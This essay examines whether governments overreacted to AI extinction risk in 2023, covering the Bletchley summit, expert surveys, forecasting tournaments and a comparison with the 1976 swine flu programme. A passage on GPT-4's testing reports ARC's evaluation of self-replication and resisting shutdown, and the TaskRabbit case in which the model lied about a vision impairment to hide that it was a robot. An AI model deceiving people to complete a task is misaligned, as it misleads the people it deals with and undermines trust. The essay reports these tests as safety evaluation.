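# Whether governments overreacted to AI extinction risk in 2023

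## What governments did in 2023 and why it is disputed

In 2023 several governments, led by Britain and the United States, began to treat the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity as a policy matter. Britain founded an institute to test the most capable AI systems, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration on the subject at a summit in England. Here, "the 2023 turn" means both this shift of attention and the policies that resulted. Critics have called it a panic, a product of hype or the work of corporate lobbyists, while its defenders regard it as a late response to a real danger.

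People on both sides often confuse extinction risk, existential risk and present harms. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction. Existential risk also covers the chance that people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, false information and lost work.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. These models can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. Governments adopted much the same wording in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, but they also included certain narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The most capable models change over time, so a policy for frontier AI covers different models from one year to the next.

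### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to read, write and converse from vast amounts of text. ChatGPT soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). By spring 2023 paying customers could use a stronger model, GPT-4.

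The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark, dates the letter 22 March, but press coverage began a week later. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since passed 31,000.

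The signatories raised both present harms and existential risk, asking about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. Much of what they wanted from governments was ordinary regulation, such as specialised agencies, audits, liability for damage, and monitoring of large concentrations of computing power. No government imposed the moratorium.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the second appeal, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the leading developers of frontier AI. No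 leader of Meta had signed. In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show everyone how many experts shared that concern.

The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who thought extinction a very remote chance could sign it alongside someone who expected it within decades. Hayward (2023) remarked the next day, in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, that a single sentence was perhaps the only way to get everyone to sign. The statement is strong evidence that many eminent people took the risk seriously, but it gives a government almost no help in deciding how much to spend on the problem, or on what.

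The US Senate held its first hearings on the new generation of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Critics have since used that testimony against him. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts it with his lobbying, fifteen months later, against what the institute considers a minor safety provision.

Biden's executive order came at the end of October, days before the British summit. Among many other things, it required developers to report on models above set levels of computing power. Michael Frank called it broad and sprawling in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the press thought the Americans had upstaged their hosts. But Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, wrote in the Blavatnik School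 of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Britain's deadline had pushed the United States to act.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China sent a delegation and joined the declaration, in which the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction". A smaller group of countries agreed with the leading developers that governments would help test the next generation of models before release.

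US Vice President Kamala Harris questioned the summit's emphasis in a speech in London on its first day. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that deprives an elderly man of his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". CSIS took this as a diplomatic version of many campaigners' complaint that attention to frontier models came at the expense of people whom AI was already hurting. Legislators then began to draft bills aimed specifically at frontier models, the best known of which was in California.

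### Britain's change of course

No government changed its position faster than Britain's. On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter made the news, ministers presented Parliament with the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). They planned to pass no new law at first and create no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, without any new legal duty to do so. Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, warned in her foreword that rushing to legislate could place undue burdens on businesses.

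Existential risk had a small place in this plan. In March, officials proposed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy, and gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most mental work) as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger that the team might track.

Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives also promised to work with a new government taskforce on frontier models, which had £100 million of initial funding. Sunak had therefore discussed existential threats with three of the extinction statement's most prominent signatories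 six days before it was published.

Even then, domestic policy did not change. On 31 May Hayward still described the government as "keenly light touch". On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers directly to the experts' warning of the week before.

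On the day of the announcement, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that the warnings seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) said policymakers had been "in a state of panic" in June. Sunak's own words in June were calmer. When an interviewer asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he spoke of jobs and of misuse by bad actors, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

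Matt Clifford, a technology investor who served as Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the government's explanation for the hurry a week after the event, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told members of Parliament that training GPT-4 had cost a rumoured $60 million, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have between 10 and 100 times that investment behind them. He said more investment reliably made models more capable, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a new model would be able to do. On this reasoning, the summit had to take place before the new models arrived, even if that meant organising it in five months.

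Sunak made his fullest statement on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He quoted the extinction statement in full, but said that people need not be "losing sleep" over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. In an analysis published that month, the UK government said there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Sunak argued for acting anyway because of how bad the outcome would be and who was giving the warning. He announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test frontier models and study their risks, because he thought developers should not be "marking their own homework". He also declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

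That refusal repeated the March policy almost word for word. Within seven months Britain had changed its diplomacy, its spending and the topics of its prime minister's speeches, but not its law on AI. The legal position began to shift only in early 2024, when ministers responded to the consultation on their March plan. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* makes a case for introducing binding requirements on the most advanced general-purpose systems later. A claim that Britain overreacted therefore needs to specify which of these changes was excessive.

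### Four explanations

On the day of Sunak's speech, before the summit opened, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, praised the prime minister's ambition but added that it would not help his legacy if hindsight showed him "simply to have over-reacted". Since then, the debate has largely been about motives and causes, with four main explanations.

Spiked's polemic *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) accuses politicians of panic, describing them as frightened people acting out a drama invented by fringe ideologies with rich backers. Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, emphasises hype, and fears that exaggerated talk of a threat many find implausible will draw effort away from present dangers. Civil society groups whose complaints CSIS reported blamed lobbying, and believed that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI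 safety for their own ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism fits the view that governments recognised the risk belatedly. In LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), weeks before the summit was announced, he complained that ministers favoured a light touch even though their own civil servants had warned of an existential threat.

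These explanations are compatible, and some people accept more than one. Martin worried about hype but still thought the summit was a very good idea. The same fact can also support two explanations. Sunak argued that leaders had a duty to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". People who see the government response as belated recognition of the risk would consider that a sensible use of expert testimony, since the developers knew their models best, while those who suspect lobbying would consider it close to an admission that the companies had set the agenda. They could both be right if the companies were sincere and also stood to gain.

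These four are not the only possibilities. Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, may have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill also thought Sunak should be taken at his word, because an AI summit was hardly going to win votes.

Explaining why a government acted does not show whether it was right to act. A minister may fund a useful laboratory out of fear, or write a bad rule after calmly reading all the evidence. If OpenAI's executives hoped to profit from regulation, their claims about the risk should be checked more carefully, but the claims could still be true. Even a real danger would not justify every policy adopted in response to it. Whether governments overreacted depends on what the evidence supported at the time and on the policies' benefits and drawbacks.

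Governments later dropped or renamed much of their 2023 agenda, with the United States leading the retreat. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in 2025, as Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) recounts. Some government oversight of frontier AI returned in 2026.

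## Setting a standard for overreaction

People who say that a government overreacted often mean only that they dislike what it did. The political scientist Moshe Maor has tried to give "overreaction" a testable meaning. In *Policy overreaction*, Maor (2012) argued that research on policy failure had neglected governments that do too much or act too soon. He defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, Maor (2014) defines underreaction as responding too slowly or too little to increased risk or opportunity, or not responding at all.

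Under these definitions, a huge programme is not an overreaction if it prevents a larger loss, but even a small one is an overreaction if it has costs and achieves nothing. In an essay for the London School of Economics, Maor counts a policy as an underreaction if another response would have produced a larger surplus of benefits over costs. He makes no such comparison for overreaction, so a programme that does slightly more good than harm does not count as one, even if a programme half the size would have done better. Most critics of excess would reasonably object to such a programme, so a test for overreaction should also compare the policy with the best alternative.

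Maor also counts perceived costs and benefits alongside objective ones. His *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. His *Disproportionate policy response* suggests several ways to measure it, including opinion surveys, cost-benefit analysis and comparison with standards set by experts. A survey can show how many people believe a government overreacted, but not whether they are right. Cost-benefit analysis comes closer to showing that, but for AI it depends on a probability of catastrophe that experts dispute.

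Governments can overreact by mistake or on purpose. Most scholars assume a mistake, but Maor thinks leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, and he cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Within a month of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, the US Congress set aside $700 billion for the banks, which it cut to $475 billion once they had stabilised. Such a policy is meant to overwhelm a panic, whatever the price. The example fits Maor's own definition poorly, because a rescue that prevented a loss larger than its cost was not an overreaction.

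Leaders may also have less admirable reasons. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that they mostly overreact on purpose when they are vulnerable to voters and want to pander to public opinion, and that they underreact to avoid blame. To prove intent, he says one must show that officials saw the policy as disproportionate, set it at a level likely to make it so, and debated the choice carefully. An approaching election does not prove any of this, and the best evidence comes from people who were there.

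Maor distinguishes a doctrine, meaning the principles behind an all-or-nothing commitment, from the rhetoric that leaders use to convince people of it. In 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and Maor regards the promise as successful policy. He classes a stated wish to wait for more information as the rhetoric of underreaction. Rishi Sunak's speech at the Royal Society both warned of extinction and refused to rush into legislation. Anyone who judges his government by the speech's most alarming sentences will overestimate what it did. Alarming words can do harm by frightening people or damaging an institution's credibility, but a critic has to show that harm.

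### Outcomes and motives

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. When the man survived, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85. When he died, they gave it −0.05, although the odds were identical. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating. A larger experiment with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

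Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes evidence of how good a decision was. After a bad result, an evaluator who does not know what the decision maker knew has some reason to suspect a bad decision, and a run of similar cases can teach people the odds. Neither point helps much here, because the British government published much of its reasoning in 2023 and there can be no run of human extinctions to learn from.

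Some critics make a related mistake when they argue that because AI has not caused human extinction, the danger must have been imaginary. A disaster with a one-in-ten chance usually does not happen, and the people who prepared for it then look foolish. Years without a disaster are some evidence about the size of a rare risk, but they cannot show that the risk was zero or that the precautions worked.

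Suspicion about motives is just as poor a guide. An essay in New Humanist says that the investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn against overregulating AI out of fear, and that people could easily dismiss him because he had money in AI companies. Campaigners use the same reasoning when they dismiss OpenAI's warnings because regulation might suit OpenAI. People with money in AI have argued both for and against regulation, so this reasoning would dismiss both sides.

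### Too much, or the wrong risk

Critics of the 2023 turn often conflate two complaints. One is that governments did too much, either by spending too much or by placing too many duties on developers. The other is that governments attended to the wrong risk. Kamala Harris's London speech made a complaint of the second kind, without asking for less regulation.

A government that has done too much should cut back, whereas one that has chosen the wrong risk should move its money and staff, and may need to spend more in total. Someone could consistently believe that Britain's AI Safety Institute was cheap and did no direct harm, yet was a mistake because its staff would have done more good working on fraud or discrimination. To support that view, a critic needs evidence that work on present harms stopped or never started because officials were busy with extinction risk. If ministers talked about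 one danger more than another, that is weak evidence that they neglected the other.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one recruit died. Government scientists found that he and several others had caught a swine flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair*, which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote in 1978 at the health secretary's request, reconstructs what officials knew and did.

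Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing between people. Almost nobody under 50 had any immunity, and no laboratory test could show how deadly it would be. Many specialists also believed that a flu pandemic came roughly every ten years and that the next was nearly due. But by March, searches across the United States and abroad had found no spread between people outside the base.

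On 10 March 1976 the expert committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. By 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, presented the pandemic as a certainty, telling the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

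President Gerald Ford announced later that month that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October, but the pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness. Early monitoring suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports more than 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death for every two million people vaccinated, which implies about 20 deaths.

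An article in the New York Times blamed political expediency and the self-interest of health officials. Neustadt and Fineberg found no party politics in the decision. Aides had warned Ford that he could only lose by it, whether or not the pandemic came, but he went ahead because he wanted to protect the public. Neustadt and Fineberg still concluded that "all-out action was a mistake".

Neustadt and Fineberg object that Sencer combined two decisions, ordering the vaccine and injecting it into everyone, when only the first was urgent. This objection does not rely on hindsight about the pandemic. Officials had to order the vaccine quickly because manufacturers grew it in eggs and would soon lose their supply, but they did not have to decide in March to vaccinate everyone. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead,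 and nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine, prepared to use it, and begun injections only after a second outbreak.

The evidence for a pandemic soon weakened. Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief at the time, later wrote in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that there had been no further spread anywhere in the world by early April. An editorial in *Nature* urged caution about mass vaccination. In April and May, a panel of 15 American experts put the chance of further outbreaks at 10% and expected any epidemic to resemble the milder ones of 1957 and 1968. Ford's government continued with its plan. He had attached no conditions to it in March, so he had no agreed reason to change it.

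Sencer and Millar (2006), who helped run the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, defend the decision to vaccinate in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. The programme's direct cost was small compared with that of a pandemic, and officials feared that if they waited for the disease to spread, they would be unable to vaccinate people fast enough. Had it spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk of paralysis. But Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

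By a rough calculation, experts could have disagreed a hundredfold about how many deaths to expect. The calculation assumes that a new 1918 would kill Mathews's million people, although antibiotics would have reduced the toll. An expert who gave a pandemic a 2% chance, and a 2% chance of being that deadly if it came, should have expected 400 deaths on average (1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). An expert who put both chances at 20% should have expected 40,000. Even 400 expected deaths makes a fair case for buying vaccine. But whether it was right to inject people before a second outbreak depends on how many more lives early injections would save than a stockpile. Sencer's staff thought a stockpile useless, because immunity took two weeks to develop and air travel would spread the virus faster than that. Sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within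 two months if the virus had reappeared.

Verdicts still differ, partly because no pandemic came to settle the point. Neustadt and Fineberg have the better argument, because the evidence was weakening months before the first injection and a stockpile would have kept much of the protection. Sencer and Millar's maxim also holds only if overreacting does little harm, and they leave out the harm to the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion. After 1976 it risked being accused of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new.

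People who worry about AI disagree about the same trade-off. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks society is not yet worried enough but fears it might end up overreacting. It also quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says underreaction is "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly".

### Four questions for the policies of 2023

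- **How strong was the evidence at the time?** The evidence that counts is what officials knew in 2023 or could have found out, including how far experts disagreed. It also matters whether a "possible" danger became a certain one on its way up to ministers, as it did in 1976.
- **How large and costly was the response?** The costs include public money, legal duties on companies, officials' time and any loss of credibility. They include speeches only where someone can show that the speeches did harm.
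- **Did the response fit the risk?** A policy should make the particular danger less likely or less severe, and do so better than the alternatives, including a smaller policy or one aimed at present harms.
- **Could governments reverse it?** Stockpiling vaccine left officials free to change their minds, while injecting it did not. An AI policy is easier to correct if it has a review date, or a stated condition for expanding or ending it, and if a later government can undo it without much loss.

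## Testing the claim of belated recognition: the evidence available in 2023

People who defend the 2023 turn as belated recognition claim both that there was good reason by 2023 to worry about extinction and that governments had neglected the danger until then. The first claim can be true without the second, because a government that had looked at the risk, found the evidence weak and waited for better evidence would not have neglected it. Nobody could point to an AI system that had come close to killing everyone, so the case for worry rested on the opinions of people who understood the technology and on tests of existing models.

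### What AI researchers believed

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Most respondents saw one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| What respondents had to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
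|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. All three versions include permanent disempowerment, so they measure existential risk, and the chance of extinction alone must be lower.

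The second probability should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI might destroy or disempower humanity. Yet the second median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace's team had assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably made the difference. Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, and they accept that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

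Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey replied, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The team tried to prevent this by paying $50 and describing the subject vaguely in the invitation. They also compared samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were markedly less likely to respond, but most such traits had little connection with people's views. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so most were not enthusiasts for the topic. None of this rules out bias, because the people who ignored the invitation may have differed in ways that public records don't show.

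About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones. More of them worried about false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. And 55% thought that people's fears about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. A researcher can believe that and still, without contradiction, think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe.

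Ministers could not have used these results when they made their decisions, because Grace's team published them in January 2024, but they could have used the 2022 edition. Far fewer people had answered its extinction questions (149 and 162), but the medians were the same, at 5% and 10%. The expected date of machines that outperform people at every task did change. It moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

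### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked participants for months of work, whereas a survey respondent may spend only a few seconds on a question about the end of humanity. Of the 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", whom the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The other 89 were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

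Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for well-written reasons. They could not reward people for being right about extinction by 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded those who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about eight times lower. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

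The tournament's question was narrower than the survey's because it counted only outcomes in which AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Many participants gave low figures because they thought that reaching every island and remote village would be extremely hard and that an AI system would have little reason to try. That is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't address permanent loss of control. Superforecasters gave a much higher figure, 2.13%, for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity.

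After four months of discussion, the two groups were about as far apart as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, since no result would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

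The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had suggested many of the worried participants. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Waiting would not soon settle the disagreement either, because one of the best tests they could devise that would resolve by 2030 was likely to close only about 5% of the gap.

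Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

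The superforecasters' record is mostly on politics and economics over a year or two, so it is a limited reason to trust their forecasts of AI extinction risk. The experts may have been unusually inclined to worry about AI. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Later results do not settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on questions resolved by mid-2025, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

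The most useful result for a finance ministry may be how participants said they would divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to prevent different disasters. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. The superforecasters apparently thought AI was getting too little money at the time. But when the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion if nothing were already being spent, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.

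All the tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, and the institute published them in July 2023. They were therefore available to officials before the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, but not when Sunak met the developers in May.

### What the tests of GPT-4 had shown

OpenAI published its own tests alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model do harmful things, often using an early version with few safeguards.

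The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the test closest to the extinction debate, on whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. Its researchers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and pass work to copies of itself. They then examined whether the system, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. They found it ineffective at this.

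In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model, having reasoned that it should hide that it was, replied that it had a vision impairment. The story makes GPT-4 sound more independent than it was, because human testers had helped it heavily, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out. The episode still showed that a model could deceive someone to finish a task.

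Specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine. But its multi-step instructions were often vague or wrong, and the specialists could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Security experts found that it wrote convincing fraudulent emails but was poor at turning software flaws into working attacks.

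Nothing here suggests that GPT-4 could threaten humanity, but the tests were too limited to show that it was safe. ARC could not train the model further for the task and never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI accepted that ARC would need to train the model further and test the released version before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement". The results applied even less to later models, which Matt Clifford told members of Parliament would have at least ten times as much investment behind them.

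By 2023, this evidence gave good reason to treat catastrophe as a real possibility that deserved investigation, but not to think it likely or close.

### What governments had said before

Governments had heard of the danger long before 2023. Barack Obama's administration discussed superintelligent AI in a report published in its last months, and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. Officials reasoned that the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research into longer-term risks.

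The European Commission based its first proposal for the AI Act on what people would use a system for. Uses such as hiring and policing carried strict duties, but there were no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the systems that later caused most of the alarm had no clear place in the scheme. British ministers went further in the national AI strategy published under Boris Johnson, promising to take seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence whose aims conflicted with human ones. But by March 2023 officials were still only suggesting that a future team might monitor that risk.

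The charge of neglect fits Britain better than the United States. The Americans had considered the question and given a reason for waiting, which was fair when no general-purpose chatbot existed. Researchers did not bring forward their expected dates for human-level machines between 2016 and 2022, so officials had not ignored a change in expert opinion on timing. Britain, however, had declared the risk serious and then done little about it.

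Governments also lacked the means to test frontier models themselves. OpenAI had picked the people who tested GPT-4 and decided which versions they could see. A government that wanted a second opinion in March 2023 would have needed access to a frontier model and staff who could examine it. Britain announced its own testing institute seven months later. The claim of belated recognition is strongest here, because a state can want its own experts on a technology that is spreading so quickly without believing in a 5% chance of extinction.

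### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Many people would object that the figures above are worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, make this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail here.

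Induction means estimating a risk from similar past events. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from the records of other drivers in the same city. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction means working out a risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a huge one will occur. No such theory exists for technological progress and government. Some people have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many calculations a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates,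 and they see no bearing on whether people could control the resulting AI.

That leaves subjective probability, where a forecaster gives a number based on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons tournament participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. They also point out that the estimates of an AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100.

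Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show who exaggerates rare risks, although a good one would be some reason to trust a forecaster who cannot explain a number. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, but this affects only about one question in a hundred, and the scoring penalty each time is tiny. The two would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, before the better one reliably came out ahead.

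Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck far outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough by a rough calculation. The tournament had 59, which is still far too few.

They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report a higher number. Averaging many guesses would not remove an error they share. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

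Their last argument is that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify must give those companies a justification other than a forecaster's guess that the risk is 10%.

### Acting without a reliable number

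The usual reply is that governments make a judgement about probability even when they refuse to estimate it. A minister who spends nothing on a risk is treating it as too small, or too hard to reduce, to be worth the money, and has no better method for judging this than people who give estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about probability when they write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk.

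A minister also doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a programme costs £100 million, the sum Britain first gave its taskforce, and removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive and a risk of 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure, it would save about 3,000 lives on average (8 billion × 0.0038 × 0.0001), at roughly £33,000 each. If the risk were one in a million, it would save less than one life on average. A government prepared to spend £2 million to save a life should fund the programme if it thinks the risk is higher than about 1 in 16,000, which is roughly one-sixtieth of the superforecaster's figure.

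But the calculation depends just as much on the one ten-thousandth, which is invented. None of the surveys included a question about how far any particular policy would reduce the danger. A forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what governments will do. In the 2023 study, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention. Citing their lower estimates as proof that the attention was unnecessary would be circular.

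The reply is also not enough on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would act on their forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Governments are right to ignore aliens, even though doing so also assumes a probability. AI is different because there is some indirect evidence of risk: well-funded companies are trying to build systems that outperform people, the systems keep improving, and many of the people who know them best are worried. That evidence is good enough to take the possibility seriously, but much too weak to decide between estimates of 0.4% and 5%.

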